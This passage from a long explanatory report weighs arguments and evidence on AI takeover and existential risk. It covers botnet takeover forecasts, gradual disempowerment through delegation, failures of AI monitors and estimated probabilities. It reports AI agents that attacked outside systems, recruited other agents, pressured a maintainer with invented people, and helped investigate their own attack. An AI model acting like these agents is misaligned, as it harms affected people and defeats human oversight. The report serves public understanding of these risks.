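But giving away 21p is much less serious than betraying an employer, and the study didn't test whether AI could talk anyone into breaking a rule. In the closest real case, one of AISI's agents used invented people to pressure a software maintainer, and he refused. Hackenburg and colleagues do raise the possibility that a misaligned AI might influence the people who audit it. Those people spend far longer reading what the AI writes than the 14 minutes of the study's median conversation.

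### Help in the laboratory

Many researchers worry most about harm from a dangerous disease, because it could spread after the people or agents who released it had lost control. A model can describe laboratory work, but somebody has to do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of work involved in producing a virus.

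Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The people with AI had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because practical skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

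So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have hindered the beginners slightly or more than doubled their success.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since the models date from mid-2025 and newer tools make fewer errors. But the trial's participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and these tasks would make a real attempt harder. The trial also did not test trained biologists, whom an agent would have good reason to prefer over beginners if it needed people to do physical work.

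### Amodei's forecast about the internet

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is one of the few takeover warnings that give both a date and a size for the damage. Writing in September 2026, Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm as misaligned as the July agents, but more capable, could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to grow if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

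This forecast describes what agents could do but gives no probability that they will do it. It assumes that AI keeps improving as fast as it has since the summer of 2026. Zero Energy gives that assumption some support, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took. The forecast also assumes that agents stay as misaligned as they were in July. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction in attacks on outside systems counts against that, if companies use the same precautions in their own tests, where the July attack began.

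The swarm would also need a reason to take over the whole internet. Bostrom argued that more computers might help with almost any goal, but an agent trying to pass a test, as the July agents were, has little use for that many.

Finally, the defenders would have to fail nearly everywhere. The internet is made up of many separately run networks, whose owners can disconnect machines, wipe them and restore them from backups. This would be slow and very expensive, and a persistent botnet might reinfect machines as fast as people cleaned them. But most hijacked laptops and routers couldn't run a frontier model, so the agents directing the botnet would still depend on data centres, where people can cut the power.

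Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would make this one of the most expensive disasters in history, but it would still be less than 1 per cent of what the world produces in a year and below the trillion-dollar threshold Carlsmith suggested for his fourth premise. People would probably die as hospitals and food deliveries broke down, but humanity would survive. For the loss to be permanent, the agents would have to stop people from building a new network without them, and Amodei doesn't claim that they could do that within a year.

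### Why capability may not become power

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI will change the world profoundly but gradually, as electricity and the internet did. It distinguishes capability from power. For example, a model may be able to run an electricity grid, but it has no power over one until somebody connects it. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Kapoor says that even capable systems can wield power in the real world only through the choices of people and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor also list forms of control that don't rely on the AI's good intentions, including monitoring, audits, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs.

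Their argument is strongest where people hand over power deliberately. A bank may spend years on trials, contracts and regulators' questions before it lets an AI approve loans, and the plan can be rejected at any stage. An agent that breaks into the bank bypasses those stages. The Astra models began Zero Energy without a password, and no committee had to approve what they did next. Slow adoption therefore gives little protection against stolen access, though the cut-offs and access limits would still help.

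An agent that seized control would still face physical limits. If it controlled a steelworks' computers, it couldn't make ore arrive sooner or replace a broken furnace without people to do the work. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, concedes that adoption is slow where safety matters and that capable systems may still be unreliable. It objects that AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, but AI might do that without being able to seize control.

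### Why extinction is hard to bring about

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research organisation, tried to work out how AI could kill everyone. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American that they asked only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They considered nuclear war, disease and climate change, and counted only the death of every human being as extinction. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but didn't rule it out. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that they found nuclear war and climate change unlikely to cause it and thought pandemics a bigger threat.

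The standard is demanding because even a disease that killed 9,999 people in every 10,000 would leave more than 800,000 alive, many of them in remote places. To kill the rest, AI would have to find them while the industries that supplied its chips and electricity were collapsing.

The study is good evidence against casual talk of extinction, but it doesn't address existential catastrophes that people survive. Vermeer's team deliberately excluded the collapse of society, and an AI that ruled over living people would not have counted either.

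GZERO Media, the political scientist Ian Bremmer's news company, objects that the warnings are vague. It points out that Coxon, when pressed on how AI would end humanity, mentioned a new virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. GZERO calls these "crisis risks" that could cause panic and even deaths but would not end civilisation. It wants regulation but thinks bunkers are unnecessary.

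The complaint about vagueness is fair, because "a hacking spree" describes a means of harm without anything that would make the harm permanent. But calling an event a crisis, rather than something worse, assumes that people can recover from it. GZERO also bases part of its argument on the limits of present systems, which are weaker evidence about the systems that Coxon fears.

### Copies, speed, helpers and shared defences

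Those who take the fifth premise seriously reply that people have never faced an opponent quite like a capable AI agent. Unlike a human conspirator, it can run as thousands of copies that share what they learn. In July one agent's note drew in about 1,200 others. But each copy also gives people another chance to notice, and defenders can run thousands of copies too.

Agents' speed gives them an advantage at the start. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC wants organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, and OpenAI took more than a week to discover what its agents were doing. The advantage shrinks after that. Agents can copy a file in seconds, but a power station takes years to build, and any plan that needs factories can go no faster than construction and transport allow. That gives people time to respond if they know what is happening.

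Agents could get around some physical limits by finding people to help. Some would do it for money, perhaps without knowing that their client was a machine. Others might share the agents' aims, or work for a government that believed it controlled the agents. This weakens the argument that AI can do nothing without human help, because it would need only a few thousand people, and criminal gangs recruit helpers all the time. But helpers can also confess, quarrel or demand more money, and a plan becomes harder to keep secret as it involves more of them.

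The most serious reply is that defenders may depend on the same AI as the attackers. Suppose that five checks each catch 80 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same model and miss the same attacks, the chance could be as high as 1 in 5. The July investigators faced a mild form of this problem when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of an attack it had taken part in.

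Companies can reduce this danger by using different models for different checks and keeping some checks that use no AI. This protects them less if Amodei is right that different companies' systems may all fail together.

### Finding the step where people could stop it

A reader can test any takeover scenario by finding the last point where people could still stop it, then asking what would have to fail there. A scenario is weak if it requires every government to do nothing for a year, however clever the AI is. It deserves more attention if it depends on a kind of failure that has already happened, as when OpenAI's staff traced an alarm to a test and let the test continue.

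| Scenario | Where people could still stop it | What would have to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into one company | Security staff notice and disconnect the affected machines | Nobody is watching, or staff dismiss the alarm |
| Agents spread across many networks | The developer shuts down the model, and owners isolate and restore their systems | Copies run elsewhere, and they reinfect systems faster than people can clean them |
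| Agents seek to release a deadly disease | Suppliers and laboratories refuse the work, or health services contain the outbreak | Skilled people help, and containment fails on every continent |
| Agents run services that people need | A government orders a shutdown and accepts the disruption | Nobody can run the services without the agents |

Anyone who describes one of these takeover scenarios should be able to say which failure they expect and why. Superior intelligence isn't a sufficient explanation, because even a very clever agent needs electricity, and people can cut off its power if they know where the supply is.

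Stopping agents that run essential services is a different problem, because they may never have broken into any system and there may be no attack to detect. People could know exactly how to shut the agents down and still not do it, because that would stop trains, wage payments and the water supply.

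## Could people hand over control themselves?

People could gradually lose control by handing over their work and decisions to AI systems, even if each system did roughly what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the best-known version of this argument. Unlike Carlsmith's argument, it doesn't depend on misaligned agents that seek power.

### Why institutions serve people

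Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mainly because institutions can't function without people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Companies pay workers because they need the work, and people use those wages to buy much of what companies sell. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a dictator has some reason to keep people healthy and educated.

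If AI did nearly all the work, money would go to whoever owned the AI, and companies would have less reason to make what everyone else wanted. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy, and a harsher one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. No country has yet had job losses on anything like that scale. Early figures could also be misleading, because in one simplified model wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

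For the state, the closest precedent is oil. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a government that lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens, who tend to have less say in how it rules. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If it also had automated police and soldiers, it would not have to worry about them refusing orders. But Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong, which suggests that dependence on taxpayers is only one of the things that keep governments answerable.

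The argument about culture is weaker. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its believers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove that limit by producing and passing on ideas itself. Their early example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney still depended on people to post those conversations, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that the harm was small.

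A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income from AI profits. That solves the immediate economic problem, but citizens now depend on the government for money, while the government no longer depends on them for taxes. They could still vote, and that might protect them for a while. But the vote would be harder to defend against a government that could cut off their income and didn't need their work.

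### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligence seizes control. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example, which does not require a superintelligence, is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, and criminals can break into household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people disbelieve official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

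*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups Kasirzadeh's idea and gradual disempowerment as "gradual loss of control", but they describe very different outcomes. Society breaks down in Kasirzadeh's account, whereas the society that Kulveit and colleagues describe might run very well, with less crime and faster growth, while people lose their say in it. A series of blackouts and bank failures would therefore support her account but be little evidence for or against theirs.

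Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has recovered from the collapse of civilisations before. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads, but most economies also recovered from it, and a connected world can send help too. Her scenario explains how AI could contribute to a terrible disaster better than it explains why the survivors could never rebuild. Gradual disempowerment better explains why the loss would be permanent, because people might no longer know how to do the work or have any way to influence institutions.

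### How a bank could lose the ability to say no

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications a month. A loan officer spends an hour and a half on each and works 150 hours a month, so the bank employs 100 officers.

At first, an AI system only writes a recommendation, and an officer reads the whole file and decides. If the system failed, the officers would go back to working as they did before.

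The recommendations are good, so the bank lets the AI decide and has an officer review each decision before the letter goes out. A review takes six minutes, so seven officers can do them all, and the bank lays off the other 93.

Rival banks then start answering applicants in seconds. To keep up, the bank stops reviewing every decision. Instead, two officers check a random sample of 200 files a month and find few mistakes.

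After some years, the bank receives 50,000 applications a month because its service is so fast. The AI now also designs the loans, with terms that change with each borrower's circumstances, and the last two officers have retired. To go back to human decisions, the bank would need 500 officers, who would have to learn to price loans that no person has priced before.

When the 93 officers left, the bank could no longer do without the AI, and going back became hard. Nobody would have noticed a loss of control at that moment, because a person still approved every loan and could overrule the AI. The bank might have rehired the officers within a few months, but after several years they would have other jobs, and few young people would have trained to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues expect training to decline even earlier, because people avoid learning work that they think AI will soon do.

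Going back is also harder if other banks have made the same change. A single bank that changes its mind can hire loan officers from its rivals, but if every bank has replaced its officers with AI, there is nobody to hire. If a government then ordered all the banks to switch off their AI, most lending would stop for months at least. Yet each of the managers' decisions may have been reasonable, since each change saved money and the AI may have judged applicants more fairly than tired officers did.

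### How well people check a machine's work

The bank's second stage depends on officers catching the AI's mistakes in six minutes. People often miss such mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect among 27 radiologists. Each read 50 breast scans with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

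A hospital would not keep a system that was wrong so often, so the experiment doesn't show how many cancers doctors miss in practice. But rarer mistakes might be harder to catch, because reviewers would have learned to trust the system. The most experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions best, and an organisation that stops training people will eventually run out of experienced reviewers.

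### How far delegation has gone

AI companies have probably delegated the most to AI. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, which summarises a METR report, agents in these companies often have permissions comparable to those of employees. METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of agents. Google said it used AI in almost all work that involves writing code, and Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's AI research.

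At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, said that agents now do so much so fast that detailed human supervision is often impossible. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. This isn't yet a loss of control, because people can still set the rules and investigate what the monitor flags. But they won't find problems the monitor misses unless they also check some of the unflagged work themselves.

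*Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more and struggles to engage deeply with the model's explanations. This is one researcher's account of his own work, but it resembles the bank's second stage. Selsam also presumably understands the risk better than most loan officers would.

Competition from criminals and spies adds to the pressure to hand over control. Testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes a suspected Chinese group that used an agent against Asian technology companies. The agent could map a target and choose its own tools. A defender who waits for a person to approve every response may be too slow to stop such an attack.

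Finance has had this problem for much longer, though mostly with simpler programs than today's agents. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged in minutes, and most recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that prices steadied after an automatic five-second pause in an important futures market. Nobody could have assessed the situation in five seconds, but people had written the rule for the pause beforehand. People can therefore keep some control over a process too fast to supervise if they foresee how it might fail. Kasirzadeh fears that more advanced trading systems will interact in ways nobody foresees.

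Armies usually say that a person makes the final decision to attack. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, Yuval Abraham (2024) reported how the Israeli army made such decisions. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target suggested by an AI system before approving an air strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only helped analysts. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check the figures. If the account is accurate, a human approved each strike without exercising much judgement.

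Some trading firms have already reached the bank's last stage, because no person could trade at the speed of their programs. But a regulator could close one of these firms, and the rest of the economy would probably cope. The danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe begins when essential services also depend on programs whose work no person could take over.

### Whether owners and voters could take it back

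Hardly anyone says they want this outcome. Even Meta's AI chief, Wang, warned in November that "we should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Shareholders can replace managers who delegate too much, and voters can replace governments. In a September poll reported by the Associated Press and carried by WPXI, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

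Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this a general objection. He says that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, each change reinforcing the next, whereas in history people have organised, resisted and changed course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

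Jedlička slightly overstates his case, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether people would notice and organise. But he is right that neither paper gives opposition much weight, and the bills and protests of late 2026 are the kind of reaction he has in mind. He still thinks people are at risk, because the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause severe conflict, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail.

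Kulveit and colleagues reply that whoever resists first is at a disadvantage. If our bank had kept all 100 officers, it would have lost customers to faster rivals, and a country that restricts AI alone may fall behind its neighbours. Resistance also has to come early, while going back is still practical, and at that stage most customers are just getting their loans sooner. The present public mood is therefore encouraging, but people are mostly reacting to job losses, data centres and rogue agents, and a bank that gets slightly better every year gives them much less to protest about.

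Laws written for rogue agents may not help either. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress proposed in July 2026, would let officials order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". Henrys's *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* defines this as a risky action the developer did not intend. The bank's AI did what its developer intended at every stage, so officials would have no grounds to use the law. If they shut the model down anyway, the lending would stop.

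Ownership offers some protection, but less than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect because the aristocrats lost power to other people, and many of them stayed rich. But it does show that people can keep their property and still lose influence when something else becomes the main source of wealth.

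### Competition and the people in command

Another objection is that many companies and countries will have capable AI, so no single system could control everything. This reasonably answers the fear of a lone superintelligence, but it is much less reassuring here, because competition is what made the bank stop reviewing its loans. Ten thousand AI-run companies could keep one another in check without any of them answering to people. Competition helps people if companies are competing to sell to them, which requires people to have money to spend.

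Other critics think the real danger is the few people who control the systems. According to Common Dreams, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote, "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists". Common Dreams adds that surveillance and workplace monitoring can already expand the power of governments and companies. A columnist in ITWeb, a South African technology publication, points out that people gave every so-called rogue system its access and permissions, and fears ambitious leaders with poor judgement and democratic institutions too weak to hold them to account.

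These critics are right that if AI systems obey orders, somebody is giving the orders. They also agree with Kulveit and colleagues on more than the argument over software suggests. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and tax collectors, who have sometimes refused to cooperate. A ruler with machines to do those jobs would have much less to fear from everyone else. The two sides disagree mainly about who would end up in charge.

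Kulveit and colleagues expect that even the people at the top may lose control, because those who insist on understanding every decision will lose to those who don't. Kokotajlo compares the future leaders of an automated AI company to a board of directors whose company consists entirely of AIs. They would rely on AI-generated explanations to know what was happening. A board's power to dismiss its managers is little use if it can't tell when they are misleading it or has nobody to replace them with.

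Rule by a few people seems more likely, at least at first, because it requires only obedient AI and leaders who want more power. It would be an existential catastrophe if it became permanent, but it is less clear whether it could. Past dictators have lost power because they died, quarrelled with their allies or lost wars. Automated armies and police would protect future rulers from mutiny and revolution, but those rulers could still die or fight one another.

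### Where present harms come in

Suppose that in the third stage the bank's AI refuses a woman a loan, and nobody at the bank can tell her why. The refusal harms her now, and it is also a sign that the bank has given up a decision it may be unable to take back. Fair-lending campaigners and people who fear a permanent loss of control would both have reason to investigate.

Kasirzadeh thinks studying the two dangers separately is a mistake. She recalls that in 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of AI's social harms, and that he did not consider Gebru's concerns "existentially serious". If harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, some of the harms that worry Gebru could be early stages of the catastrophe that worries Hinton.

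The present harms that belong to the early stages of disempowerment are those that leave people less needed, less able to find out what is happening, or less able to reverse a decision. Unexplained refusals of loans and benefits qualify, and so does constant monitoring at work if it makes employees afraid to object. Voice-cloning fraud does serious harm, but its victims haven't handed a decision to AI. It would matter to Kasirzadeh's argument only if it became so common that people stopped trusting phone calls.

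Researchers can also measure these early stages without first settling the argument about superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision. A simpler useful measure for a single bank or ministry would be how many of its staff could still do the work if the AI stopped working.

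## How likely is an existential catastrophe?

AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate, and every stated probability is a judgement. Estimates range from less than one in ten thousand to near certainty. Much of that spread reflects real disagreement, but part of it comes from people estimating different things.

### Who has said what

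The estimate that drew the most attention in September 2026 came from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but its opening summary changes the period to "this decade", which ends years sooner. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC the same week that 10 per cent within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

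Jacob Coxon and Alex Turner, who proved the theorems about power-seeking and later worked at Google DeepMind, testified to the New York City Council on 5 October. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports their estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports those of Marcus Williams and Geoffrey Irving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes older statements by Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the two extremes in the table.

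| Who | When | Outcome | Period or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | By 2025 | "Doom", not defined | None given | 99.9% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Jacob Coxon | October 2026 | Humanity loses control, which "could end in human extinction" | "On the current path" | Over 50% |
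| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Alex Turner | October 2026 | AI takeover | None given | About one in three |
| Dario Amodei | By 2025 | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | None given | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given | 20% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
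| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | About 10% |
| Yann LeCun | By 2025 | "Doom", not defined | None given | Under 0.01% |

Only four of these people were clearly estimating extinction. Coxon's figure is for loss of control, which could leave everyone alive, so his figure for extinction might be far lower. Amodei's wording could include a disaster from which people recover. News reports often miss these differences. Chivers (2026), headlined *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which is alarming but isn't a prediction of extinction.

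The period an estimate covers matters just as much. A constant risk of 10 per cent per decade would amount to about 54 per cent by the end of 2100. Someone who says 10 per cent for the next ten years may therefore be much more pessimistic than someone who says 20 per cent with no deadline. Few people expect the risk to stay constant, though, and many of those who worry most expect the next decade or two to determine whether a catastrophe happens.

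An estimate that depends on a condition can also look higher than its author intended. Suppose Williams thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would remove the danger. His 70 per cent, which assumes neither happens, would then become an overall estimate of 35 per cent. None of these adjustments could reconcile LeCun's estimate with Yampolskiy's, because the two plainly disagree about how dangerous AI is.

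### What AI researchers answer in surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about these risks four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. One question asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent.

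AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The median was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The mean is higher because a few people gave very high answers. Across all three versions of the question, about half the researchers gave at least 10 per cent and about a quarter gave at least 25 per cent.

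Researchers' answers depend on how the question is worded. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on the wording. In the 2024 survey, wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI will be able to do people's work. The researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automated until 2098. Since their answers to two such similar questions differed by 56 years, they probably don't have a firm estimate of the chance of extinction either.

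Another weakness is that most researchers didn't reply. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the latest survey and received 2,052 responses. A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may have been less likely to answer the 2023 survey. If, for example, 51 per cent of those who replied would put the risk at 10 per cent or more, but only 17 per cent of the others would, the figure for everyone would be about 20 per cent. The bias could also run the other way, because the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the surveys' methods.

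Self-selection can be extreme. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience an adapted version of the question, and the median answer was about 50 per cent. By contrast, Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. Both results can be true, since a person may give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still think more often about something else.

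The 2024 answers also predate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2024 survey, 34 per cent wanted slower progress. Concern may have grown, but the questions and samples differ, and wanting to slow development doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks a catastrophe is.

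AI models' estimates are similar to the researchers'. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models from 33 developers gave a median estimate of 10 per cent on the AI Impacts question, with nine-tenths of the estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The models were trained on text written by people, probably including reports of these surveys, so their similar estimates add little evidence.

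### Experts against superforecasters

In a tournament whose results it published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that, by 2100, AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 12 per cent among experts and about 2 per cent among superforecasters.

Both groups gave lower figures for extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* compares their estimates of extinction from all causes, about 6 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters, with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16 per cent. But Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which includes futures that people survive, so part of the gap comes from the different definitions.

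In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagree so much about the risk. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, it recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks on the project, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. The debate changed their views little, and at the end the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, while the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

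A gap that wide, after so much discussion, more likely comes from general expectations about how quickly the world changes and how well people correct their mistakes than from facts that one side hadn't heard. The experiment can't show what experts in general believe, because the institute chose people who already disagreed strongly. It found the worried participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

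The institute's 2026 panel shows how much depends on the pace of AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period:

| If AI progress to 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

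These figures would leave out a permanent loss of control that killed nobody, but would include a disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild. The existential risk could therefore be higher or lower than these figures.

Superforecasters put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70 per cent, slightly above the experts' 62 per cent. But judging by the earlier tournament, the two groups disagree about whether serious harm could grow into something far worse.

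### Carlsmith's calculation

In 2021 Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable agents become feasible | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
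| Some misaligned agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Some of them permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In one line, the calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate of the risk to above 10 per cent. He had never claimed much precision. Low and high values for his premises gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate had varied between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

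Small changes in judgement can change the result greatly. Someone impressed by the agents of 2026 might raise the probability of the first premise to 95 per cent and, after the July attack, that of the third to 70 per cent, which gives about 13 per cent. Someone more confident that people will respond in time might instead lower the fourth to 25 per cent and the fifth to 5 per cent, which gives about 0.25 per cent. These results differ more than fiftyfold, although each person changed only two of the six numbers, and informed people hold views like both.

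The second pair of values comes from a group of superforecasters whom Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked to assess the premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) presents their results. The superforecasters put the chance that all six premises are true at 1 per cent. But their figures for the last three premises, 25, 5 and 40 per cent, multiply to 0.5 per cent, so the product of all six can't be higher than that. The two results can differ because a group's typical answers about the separate premises needn't multiply to its typical answer about all six together.

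Others have done the calculation with their own numbers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, got 3 per cent and later about 4, according to the Alignment Newsletter. Nate Soares, who thinks capable AI will arrive sooner and be much harder to align, got more than 77 per cent. The calculation helps identify where such estimates disagree, but it can't settle the disagreement.

### How the sum can go wrong

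Later steps depend on earlier ones, and people find this hard to allow for. Suppose there is an even chance that the world handles AI carelessly. In a careless world, two of the steps each have an 80 per cent chance of happening, while in a careful world each has a 20 per cent chance. Each step has a 50 per cent chance overall, and multiplying the two gives 25 per cent. But the chance that both happen is 64 per cent in a careless world and 4 per cent in a careful one, so the correct answer is the average, 34 per cent. Carlsmith's method accounts for this only if a person assessing the fifth premise imagines a world in which the first four have come true.

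Ignoring how the premises depend on each other can also make an estimate too high. A trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into acting together, which would make the fifth premise, permanent disempowerment, less likely.

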